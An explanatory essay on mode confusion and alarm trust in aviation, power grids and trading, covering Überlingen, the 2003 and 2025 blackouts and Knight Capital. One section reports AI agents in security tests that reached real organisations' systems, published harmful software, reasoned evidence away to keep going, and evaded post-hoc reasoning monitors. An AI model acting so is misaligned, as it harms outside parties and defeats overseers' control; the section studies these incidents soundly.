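Pilots may disregard an advisory because they think they have information that TCAS lacks. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a survey in which pilots said they sometimes did so when they could see the other aircraft or had heard its crew's intentions on the radio. In an earlier experiment by Pritchett and Hansman, pilots approaching parallel runways did not follow the alerting system in 40 percent of approaches, and the aircraft came too close together more often in those approaches than in the others.

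The researchers suspected that pilots judged the danger by a simpler rule than the alerting system's, which was more accurate. Many pilots seemed to react when the other aircraft entered a strip of airspace between the two approach paths. In a new experiment, twelve people watched simulated approaches and indicated when the other aircraft was veering toward them. The traffic display showed the strip, the more accurate rule or neither, and the automatic alert followed one of the two rules or didn't sound at all.

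When there were no alerts, people reacted at about the time given by the rule on their display. When alerts followed the accurate rule, people reacted closest to the time of the alert if the display showed that rule too, and furthest from it if the display showed the strip. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and none of the participants was an airline pilot. The result suggests that some apparent distrust of automation comes from a conflict within the cockpit, where the display gives the pilot a reason to wait when the alert calls for action.

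Pritchett and Hansman point out that counting only disobeyed alerts underestimates the problem, because a pilot who obeys an alert may have lost several seconds checking it first. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew could also consult the traffic display, but it couldn't show them that the Boeing's crew had received an advisory to descend.

### Working out which alarm to believe

Operators with more time can weigh one warning against another, but intuition about the result is unreliable. Suppose aid A detects 90 percent of faults and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of fault-free checks, while aid B detects 80 percent and gives a false alarm in 5 percent. Suppose also that faults are present in 1 percent of checks and that the aids err independently. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 checks.

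| Aid A | Aid B | Checks with a fault | Checks without a fault | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 720 | 495 | 59% |
| Alarm | Silent | 180 | 9,405 | 1.9% |
| Silent | Alarm | 80 | 4,455 | 1.8% |
| Silent | Silent | 20 | 84,645 | 0.02% |

If A sounds an alarm and B is silent, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a fault as

(0.01 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.95) = 1.9%

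Faults are so rare that most of A's alarms are false. Without B, an alarm from A would mean an 8.3 percent chance of a fault, and B's silence reduces that to 1.9 percent. An operator might expect a figure nearer 50 percent, since one fairly good aid has signaled a fault and another hasn't.

Responding to an alarm can make sense even when a fault is unlikely. In this example there are about 52 false alarms for every real fault, so the operator should respond if missing a fault would do more than 52 times as much harm as an unnecessary response. An unneeded climb does an airline very little harm compared with a collision. The decision also depends on how common faults are. If the operator already knows that the system is in trouble and faults are present in 20 percent of checks, the same pair of signals indicates a 32 percent chance of a fault.

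The calculation can be badly wrong if the aids share a data source. Suppose both read the same sensor, and A is set to be more sensitive, so that A sounds whenever B does. Among 100,000 checks, both will then sound for 800 real faults and 4,950 false alarms. The chance of a fault when both sound falls from 59 percent to 14 percent, the same as if the operator had only B's alarm. The chance when only A sounds hardly changes, at 2 percent. So the main danger of a shared source is that operators will trust agreement too much. For instance, radar controllers and TCAS both rely on the altitude that an aircraft's transponder reports, so a wrong altitude can cause the same error in both. The two AI agents that vouched for their owner by checking the same chat account also had this problem.

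A failed data feed causes a different error. If B is silent because it has been cut off, its silence is not evidence that all is well, and the chance of a fault after an alarm from A goes back up to 8.3 percent. Operators can correct for this only if they have been told that B is off, and nobody had clearly told the controller in Zurich.

### When one aid's errors lower trust in another

To use the table above, an operator has to keep track of how reliable each aid is, and people often don't. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, had people do a simulated flying task while monitoring several gauges, each with an automated aid. They found that when one aid was unreliable, people treated a perfectly reliable aid beside it as unreliable too. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) then studied false alarms and missed faults separately, and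 called the spread of distrust a contagion effect.

This habit is sometimes rational. Aids that share a manufacturer or a sensor may well share faults, so an operator who has seen one fail has some reason to doubt the others. But it is a mistake to keep doubting a good aid after plenty of evidence that it works. Because of this habit, a company can also make a reliable warning system less useful by installing a poor one next to it.

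*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people made decisions with a recommendation from an AI model, and some also saw a second opinion. People who always saw a second opinion followed the model less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. The effect was the same whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose when to ask another person for a second opinion, they sometimes avoided the model's mistakes without rejecting more of its good advice.

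## How people and agents lose track of which mode is active

An operator who weighs advice from two machines must know which mode, or setting, each is in, because the same command can have different effects in different modes. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a *mode error* as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of someone watching a film who presses "mute" on a universal remote control when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because the remote is still in its video-recorder mode and "mute" works only in its television mode.

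Sarter and Woods use the term *mode awareness* for an operator's ability to track what automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. An operator who loses this awareness experiences mode confusion, and may give the wrong command or do nothing because they expect the automation to handle something it won't.

### Modes that change by themselves

Early automation changed mode only when the operator told it to, so an operator who had forgotten the mode did no harm until the next command. Newer systems also change mode when they reach a target, such as a chosen altitude, or to stop the operator from putting the system into a dangerous state. Operators then have to notice changes they didn't ask for, and they can also err by failing to step in. A wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time. If two people can give the system instructions, each may also miss a change the other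 made.

Sarter and Woods describe an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after the pilot put it into a mode called "open descent" without realising it. In this mode the engines idle, and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Pilots could activate it in at least three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude. The pilot apparently didn't know the aircraft was that close, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or to check for one. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

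### What pilots knew about their automation

To find out how well pilots keep track of modes, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each flight took about an hour, and an instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer recorded what the pilots did. At quiet moments, the pilots also answered questions about what they would do in other situations and what they expected the automation to do.

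Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, they had to explain how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, will push the throttles forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

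Only five pilots knew the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available, and only one could predict the whole sequence of mode indications during takeoff. Near the end of the flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. The only sign of the failure there was that some indicators had disappeared, and Sarter and Woods conclude that the absence of an indication is a poor way to warn pilots.

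Experience prevented some errors. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without activating the mode that would make the aircraft pursue it, while only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did, once each. But the groups did not differ much on the abandoned takeoff. Some pilots who left out the step could explain the autothrottle's modes afterwards, which suggests that knowing how the modes work isn't enough to prevent the error.

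These results don't show how often mode confusion occurs on ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods built the scenario around problems that pilots had already reported. The pilots also described the abandoned takeoff instead of performing it, and a few said they would have held the throttles back by hand.

### Three sources of confusion

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) attributes mode problems to three difficulties, which are identifying the current mode, understanding how it behaves, and predicting what the next mode change will do. Pilots in a simulator had trouble with all three. Most didn't realise that the autothrottle was controlling engine power early in the takeoff. Six thought they could leave the automatic approach mode by pressing its button again, which doesn't work once the aircraft has locked on to the runway's signals. Most couldn't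 say when the mode for abandoning a landing would become available.

Each difficulty needs a different solution. A clearer label on the display may help a pilot identify the current mode, but it won't show what the mode does or that the mode is about to change.

### The machine's states and the user's model

Andre and Degani analyse mode errors by treating the device as a *state machine*, a set of states and the events that move the device between them. Their main example is a mistake Degani made with his car's cruise control. On a rainy night he set it to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about 10 miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. At his exit he took his foot off the accelerator, expecting the car to keep slowing down. The cruise control took over when the speed fell just below 40, and he lost control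 of the car as it sped into an intersection, where there were no other cars.

The table shows the cruise control's five states and what happens in each if the driver releases the accelerator at 60 miles per hour.

| State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed | After the driver releases the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
| On, with no speed set | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
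| On, with a speed stored but not in use | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
| Engaged, but the driver is overriding it | Driver, above 40 mph | The car slows to 40 mph, then holds that speed |
| Active | Cruise control | Doesn't apply, because the driver isn't using the accelerator |

Degani's car was in the "overriding" state, but he expected it to behave as if the cruise control were off. He couldn't see his mistake from the controls, because they looked the same as when the cruise control was on with no speed set. The same action could therefore have two results, and nothing in the car showed which one to expect.

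More generally, let δ(*s*, *u*) be the state that follows when event *u* occurs in state *s*, and let *d*(*s*) be what the display shows in state *s*. An operator who relies on the display can't predict the effect of *u* if two states *s* and *t* have the same display, *d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*), but the system behaves differently in δ(*s*, *u*) than in δ(*t*, *u*). In the car, *u* is the speed falling to 40 with the driver's foot off the accelerator.

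An operator's mental model doesn't need to include every state. A driver who only wants to slow down can treat "off" and "on, with no speed set" as the same, because the car slows in both. The model becomes dangerous when it merges states that respond differently to something the operator is about to do.

Degani would have avoided the problem if he had remembered setting a speed. Studying the manual wouldn't have helped, because even a driver who understood the cruise control perfectly couldn't have told the two states apart by looking. Andre and Degani deliberately leave memory out of their analysis because they think a display should give operators the information they need without it. This is a strict standard, but people often forget a setting that has had no effect for 10 miles.

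### Several agents with their own modes

Degani and colleagues describe the status of a system with several parts as a list of the mode each part is in. An operator can have a correct model of each agent and still be wrong about what the agents will do together.

Suppose two agents control a water tank that is 60 percent full. In automatic mode, the inlet agent adds water to keep the level at 60 percent, and in manual mode it leaves the inlet shut. In automatic mode, the outlet agent closes the drain when the level falls to 20 percent, to protect a pump, and in manual mode it leaves the drain as the operator set it. The panel has one lamp, which lights when both agents are in automatic mode. The operator opens the drain to empty the tank.

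| Inlet agent | Outlet agent | Lamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | Off | The tank empties |
| Manual | Automatic | Off | The level stops at 20 percent |
| Automatic | Manual | Off | The level stays at 60 percent |
| Automatic | Automatic | On | The level stays at 60 percent |

When the lamp is off, opening the drain can have three different results. If the level stays at 60 percent, an operator who believes both agents are in manual mode may suspect a blocked drain and start taking it apart. A separate lamp for each agent would prevent this mistake.

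The number of *joint modes*, or combinations of the agents' modes, grows quickly as agents are added. If each of *n* agents has *m* modes, there are *m*ⁿ joint modes, so five agents with four modes each have 4⁵ = 1,024. Five labels on a screen can show which joint mode is active, but not how the agents will behave together. The next change is also hard to predict, because any of the five agents could switch to any of its three other modes, which gives 15 possible next joint modes.

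The more agents an operator tracks, the more likely the operator is to be wrong about at least one agent's mode. With five agents, an operator who is right about each agent's mode 95 percent of the time is right about all five only 77 percent of the time, if the errors are independent.

These counts overstate the problem where agents don't affect one another or where many joint modes produce the same behaviour. If only pairs of agents interact, an engineer has to consider 10 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 160 cases. But one agent's mode can affect its neighbours considerably, as it did in 2025 when operators changed the mode of a power link between France and Spain.

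### A pilot and an autopilot at odds

Mode confusion can make the operator and the automation work against each other. On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 flown by the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow with 109 people on board when air traffic control told the crew to abandon the landing because the runway was occupied. The pilots activated the autopilot's go-around mode, and the aircraft began to climb. After 41 seconds, the captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing this would disconnect the autopilot.

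The captain's push on the column didn't disconnect the autopilot, because in that mode the pilot had to press a button to disconnect it. The pilots believed the autopilot was off, but it was responding to the push by adjusting the tail to raise the nose. When the aircraft reached its target altitude, the continued pressure on the column did disconnect the autopilot, and the pilots didn't notice.

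By then the tail setting and the powerful engines were forcing the aircraft into a steep climb. It stalled four times in about six minutes before the pilots regained control and landed safely. Nobody was hurt, and the German investigators found no technical fault in the aircraft.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Control room operators can be wrong about the state of their monitoring equipment as well as the equipment it monitors. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had lost its alarms without knowing it.

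FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the monitoring system kept collecting mostly correct data, so operators could have searched many separate screens to find out which lines were working. But they relied on alarms to know when to look, and the system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm software. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well, when it could also mean that the alarms weren't working.

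When the main server failed at 14:41, the alarm software moved to the backup while still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed that every program was running, although the alarm software was still stalled. The staff hadn't told the control room about the failures and didn't ask whether the alarms were working again. For part of this time, charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading.

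The regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to provide an independent check. It used a state estimator, a program that calculates the grid's condition from measurements and normally ran every five minutes. At about 12:15 the program gave a poor result. An analyst turned off its automatic schedule to look for the cause, found it, and got a good result at 13:00. He then went to lunch without turning the schedule back on. MISO's staff thought the program was running automatically, but it would run only if someone started it.

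They discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the schedule, but the program still couldn't find a solution, because its model included a line that had gone out of service at 14:02. Another coordinator, PJM, oversaw the area where that line was. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly said that the line was working, and MISO didn't check with PJM until about 15:30. The program was fully back in automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

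Meanwhile, FirstEnergy had lost two major lines, Harding-Chamberlin at 15:05 and Hanna-Juniper at 15:32. The table shows what people in the different control rooms knew at about 15:36.

| Control room | What its staff knew | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Neighbours had called about possible line problems | Its alarms had failed, and both lines were out |
| MISO | Losing Hanna-Juniper would overload another line | Hanna-Juniper was already out |
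| AEP, a neighbouring utility | A line it shared with FirstEnergy was overloaded | Hanna-Juniper was already out |

Phone calls between the control rooms could have corrected these errors, but operators judged what they heard by what their own equipment showed. At 14:32, AEP called to say that the line it shared with FirstEnergy had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed, so its operator had received no alarm and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. The line went out for good at 15:41, and a minute later a control room operator told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working.

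MISO's error was a clear case of mode confusion, because people believed a program was running automatically when it wasn't. FirstEnergy's alarm failure was a fault rather than a designed mode, but it misled operators in the same way, because the failed alarm system looked just like a working one with no alarms to show.

Mode confusion was only one cause of the blackout. The three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, even though each was carrying less power than its rated limit. Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy an hour to act between the first line failure and the start of the wider collapse, for example by cutting power to some customers. FirstEnergy might not have used that hour well, because it didn't routinely calculate what would happen if it lost another line.

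### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The same instruction can also have different effects on machines that are supposed to be identical. The trading firm Knight Capital used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. When Knight wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, it reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order. The flag had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

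According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician failed to copy the new code to one server. A flag set to "yes" now activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Knight had also moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades, and hadn't retested Power Peg. Power Peg therefore couldn't detect when it had filled an order, and it kept sending more.

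When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old code. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

The 97 emails contained the words "Power Peg disabled", which pointed directly to the old code, but staff didn't act on them before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review messages of that kind.

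While trying to stop the orders, staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still held the old code, so the flag now activated Power Peg on them too. The SEC wrote in its order that this "worsened the problem". If incoming orders were spread evenly, the share that reached faulty code would have risen from one in eight to all.

The order doesn't describe what the staff were thinking, but removing the newest change is a common response to a software failure. It works if the previous version was safe. At Knight, the previous version was the faulty one. The staff seem not to have distinguished new code that doesn't work from new code that is missing from one machine, though the two call for opposite actions.

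Only one of the eight servers was faulty, so an engineer who tested one at random would probably have missed the difference. Someone had to compare all eight to be sure of finding it. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure, and that Knight had no written procedure requiring one.

The mix-up started the unwanted orders, and missing safeguards let them grow to billions of dollars. Knight had no automatic control that compared the orders leaving its servers with those coming in. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't linked the limit to anything that could stop trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

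### AI agents that treated real systems as simulated

An AI agent can also be wrong about whether it is working in a simulation or on a real system. This distinction works much like a mode, because a command that is harmless in a simulation may do damage on a real system, although it belongs to the agent's surroundings rather than to the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model was told to find a piece of secret data in a fictional network and that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

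The people in charge also wrongly believed that the models had no way to reach a real target, so human supervision offered little protection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed old records in July 2026, months after the first incidents.

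The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

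Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, without the earlier context, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies classed 79 percent of the results as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated about 1 percent of them as signs of the real internet. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

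The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could keep working without considering it. But the original model did reach a conclusion about most of the results, and that conclusion was wrong. For example, when automatic security scanners installed the software, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. FirstEnergy's operators had similarly dismissed a correct report from outside because of what they believed about their own system.

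False belief may not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

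Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by replaying the incidents with changes, which investigators of a blackout can't do. At one point in the Mythos 5 record, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the system might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model continued with its plan about as often as before. If a false belief had been the only problem, weakening it should have changed what the model did.

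A plain one-line statement in the results that the model had reached a live computer on the public internet worked better. After seeing it, the model never continued by the same route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

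Stating the mode once at the start may therefore not be enough for an agent that works for hours. In these tests the statement was also false, so repeating it would have made matters worse. Whoever sets up the agent needs to check the connection itself.

The internal research model did stop by itself after recognising the name of a real company. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic replayed the record from that point, the model stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays.

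An agent's mistake about its setting can also spread to the software that supervises it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the surroundings as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic carried out this assessment of its own models and used language models to grade much of the evidence. It has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. Since each original incident happened only once or a few times, the differences in the models' behaviour may be partly due to chance.

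Closing accidental connections won't prevent every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

In a simulation of the original Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result may not show how they would behave on a real network.

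## How separate controllers destabilise the system they share

Controllers can push a shared system outside its limits even when all of them read it correctly, because each follows its own rule without allowing for the others. This differs from mode confusion, which starts with a false belief.

### When correct responses add up

Suppose a water tank is 10 centimetres too full. A controller reads the level once a minute and immediately corrects 80 percent of the error by removing or adding water. After three minutes the error is less than a millimetre. Now suppose the owner installs a second and a third controller with the same rule. All of them read the level at the same moment, and each corrects 80 percent of the error as if it were the only controller. The table shows the error in centimetres.

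| Minute | One controller | Two controllers | Three controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 1 | +2 | −6 | −14 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +3.6 | +19.6 |
| 3 | +0.08 | −2.2 | −27.4 |

If *n* controllers each correct a fraction *k* of the error, every round multiplies the error by 1 − *nk*. The swings grow when *nk* is more than 2, and here it is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Any one of the three controllers would steady the tank alone. Together they fail because each acts on a reading that the others' corrections are about to make out of date. If they took turns, each reading the level after the previous one had acted, three turns would bring the error down to 0.08 centimetres.

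The tank's controllers at least push in the right direction. In *self-reinforcing feedback*, the response to a disturbance makes it larger. Suppose each power plant that disconnects from a grid causes an average of *g* more to disconnect. If *g* is below 1, one disconnection leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *g*), including the first, which is 2 when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when *g* is 0.9. If *g* stays at 1 or more, the chain may continue until no plants are left on the grid. Operators may not notice *g* rising, because nothing happens until the first plant disconnects.

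Protective devices can create this kind of feedback. A relay that disconnects a plant at a dangerous voltage protects the plant's equipment, but disconnecting it may also raise the voltage for the plants that remain connected. This happened in Spain on 28 April 2025.

### Voltage and reactive power

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off power to about 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and a small part of France, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and the panel published its final report in March 2026. The panel's presentation of its findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

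Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a grid. If it gets too high, it can damage equipment. Spain's main transmission lines run at a nominal 400 kilovolts (kV), and Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV. Portugal's limit was 420 kV.

Grid operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*. In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors take in energy and give it back twice in every cycle. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow in megavars (Mvar). The flow does no useful work on average. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel far well, so equipment near an excess has to absorb it.

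A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. A lightly loaded line carries little current, so it tends to produce more reactive power than it absorbs, which raises the voltage. Several kinds of controller also affected the voltage in Spain, each following its own rule.

| Controller | Rule |
|---|---|
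| Conventional power plants | Adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes |
| Wind and solar plants | Absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their own output |
| Shunt reactors (large coils) | Absorb reactive power once an operator connects them |
| Overvoltage relays | Disconnect a plant or transformer when the local voltage passes a set limit |
| Automatic load shedding | Disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls too low |

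### The half hour before the collapse

The grid went through two episodes of oscillation, in which power, voltage and frequency swung up and down. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the panel's report. Investigators traced it to the electronic controls of generation in southern Spain. During the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern grid operators already knew.

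The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure for damping oscillations. They cut exports from Spain to France and reconnected ten transmission lines inside Spain. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. These measures stopped the oscillations and raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits.

Reconnecting a line can raise the voltage. Suppose a line produces 60 Mvar of reactive power and absorbs 100, for a net absorption of 40. An operator connects an identical line beside it to share the current. Each line now carries half the current and absorbs a quarter as much, or 25 Mvar. Together they produce 120 Mvar and absorb 50, for a net production of 70. Cutting exports has a similar effect because it reduces the load on the lines that carried the exported power.

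The operators also changed the mode of the direct-current link to France. The link had been operating like an ordinary line, whose flow responds to conditions at both ends, and they set it to carry constant power. Bialek says this had no direct effect on the voltage. But it meant the link kept exporting power while Spain was losing generation. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025), a statement by the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, defends the change as a proven way to damp oscillations and says Spain lost no European support because of it.

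### Eighty-four seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided, and the voltage on the main lines was below 420 kV. The table shows what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and the voltage rises. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
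| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses. |

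The first fall in output mattered because of the rule that Spain's wind and solar plants followed. They ran at a *fixed power factor*, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to useful power. If *P* is useful power and the power factor is cos φ, the plant absorbs

Q = P tan φ

At an assumed power factor of 0.98, tan φ is about 0.203, so a 500 MW fall in output removes about 500 × 0.203 = 102 Mvar of absorption. The voltage was already rising, so the grid needed more absorption, but a plant on this rule responds only to its own output. A plant in voltage-control mode would have absorbed more as the voltage rose.

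The next three losses totalled 2,010 MW. If all those plants had the same power factor, their disconnection removed about another 408 Mvar. The true figure may differ, partly because some of them were solar thermal plants, which generate power with steam turbines.

Each disconnection also raised the voltage by reducing the power flowing from the south-west, so the lines there carried less current and absorbed less reactive power. The reactive power a line produces is proportional to the square of its voltage, so a line produces 18 percent more at 435 kV than at 400 kV. The higher voltage led to further disconnections, which raised the voltage again.

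Small generators probably contributed too. Power Magazine reports that net demand on local grids rose by about 317 MW just before the first large disconnection, partly because rooftop solar systems switched off in response to high voltage. Grid operators mostly couldn't see or control these systems. Their owners then drew power from the grid instead of supplying it, which reduced the load on some transmission lines.

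Gaps in the data limit how precisely anyone can trace the cascade. According to passages from the final report in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), some plant owners had no fault records, and many clocks weren't synchronised well enough to establish the exact order of events. The panel couldn't determine why most of the plants in the 928 MW group disconnected. High voltage explains the overall pattern well, but some of those plants may have disconnected for other reasons.

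### Protection that made the problem worse

Bialek points out that voltage on Spain's transmission lines was still below the 435 kV limit when these plants disconnected. Voltage can be higher at a plant than on the nearest transmission line, and the panel also found relays set to trip at lower voltages than the rules required. Some of these relays tripped instantly, although a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, at least ten disconnections didn't meet the requirements.

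Even correct settings would have left little room for error. The rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. Operators could let the grid reach 435 kV, so the highest permitted voltage was at most 5 kV below the level at which a plant could disconnect.

A plant's owner has good reason to choose a cautious relay setting. The owner has to pay for a damaged transformer, but loses only a few hours of sales if the plant disconnects and others stay connected. Most of the effect of that disconnection is felt by everyone else. Cautious settings become dangerous when many plants use similar ones, because the plants then disconnect at about the same voltage, and each disconnection brings the others closer to their limits.

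Automatic load shedding, the grid's last defence, had a similar flaw. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which usually means too little generation. In Spain the frequency did fall, and the load shedding worked as designed. But disconnecting customers also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and further reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. This made the failing grid slightly worse, but investigators found that blocking the load shedding wouldn't have prevented the blackout.

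Whether protection saves a part at the expense of the whole depends on which system counts as the whole. When relays cut the lines to France, they removed Spain and Portugal's last large source of support, but they also stopped the disturbance from spreading, and the rest of Europe had no significant problems.

### Why the operators could not keep up

Reactors could have absorbed some of the excess reactive power. Operators had disconnected several during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and had been reconnecting reactors as it rose. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The rest stayed off because someone had to choose a reactor and switch it on by hand. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

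An operator who needed one minute to notice a problem, choose a reactor and connect it would have had to start at 12:31:57, while the voltage was still within limits, to finish before the Granada transformer disconnected. If the operator had started when the transformer disconnected, the reactor would have come on 33 seconds after the grid collapsed. By the end, even the five-second response that the designers of TCAS expected from pilots would have been too slow. An operator who reacted that quickly to the losses near Badajoz would have acted at 12:33:21, as the lines to France were disconnecting.

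Electronic controls work much faster. The inverters that connect solar panels to the grid can change their reactive power within milliseconds (*The Race between Protection and Control*, 2026). Most of Spain's inverters could have helped to control voltage, but the rules didn't require it. Portugal did use its wind and solar plants to control voltage, and no plant there disconnected until 12:33:18.

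Better displays might have helped earlier in the half hour. Euronews (2026) reports that the panel criticised grid operators, including Red Eléctrica, for poor real-time monitoring, and found nobody had identified a risk as the voltage approached critical levels. In the 2003 blackout, working alarms could have helped FirstEnergy's operators for about an hour. The Spanish operators could have acted on a warning at 12:25, but by 12:33 only automatic equipment could have responded in time.

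### Two accounts of who was at fault

Red Eléctrica (2026) declared that it "did not fail" in the heading of a statement issued the day the panel published its report. It blamed the oscillations, incorrect disconnections, and conventional plants that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It had planned for the day of the blackout assuming that those plants would absorb the required amount.

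The panel did find that several large conventional plants had failed to meet a requirement to match their reactive power target at least 75 percent of the time. But the rules didn't specify how quickly plants had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for missing the target. The panel also listed several causes that Red Eléctrica's statement doesn't mention, such as manually switched reactors, the small voltage margin, and the fixed power factor of wind and solar plants. ENTSO-E's presentation says that a combination of factors caused the blackout, and that the report isn't meant to assign liability.

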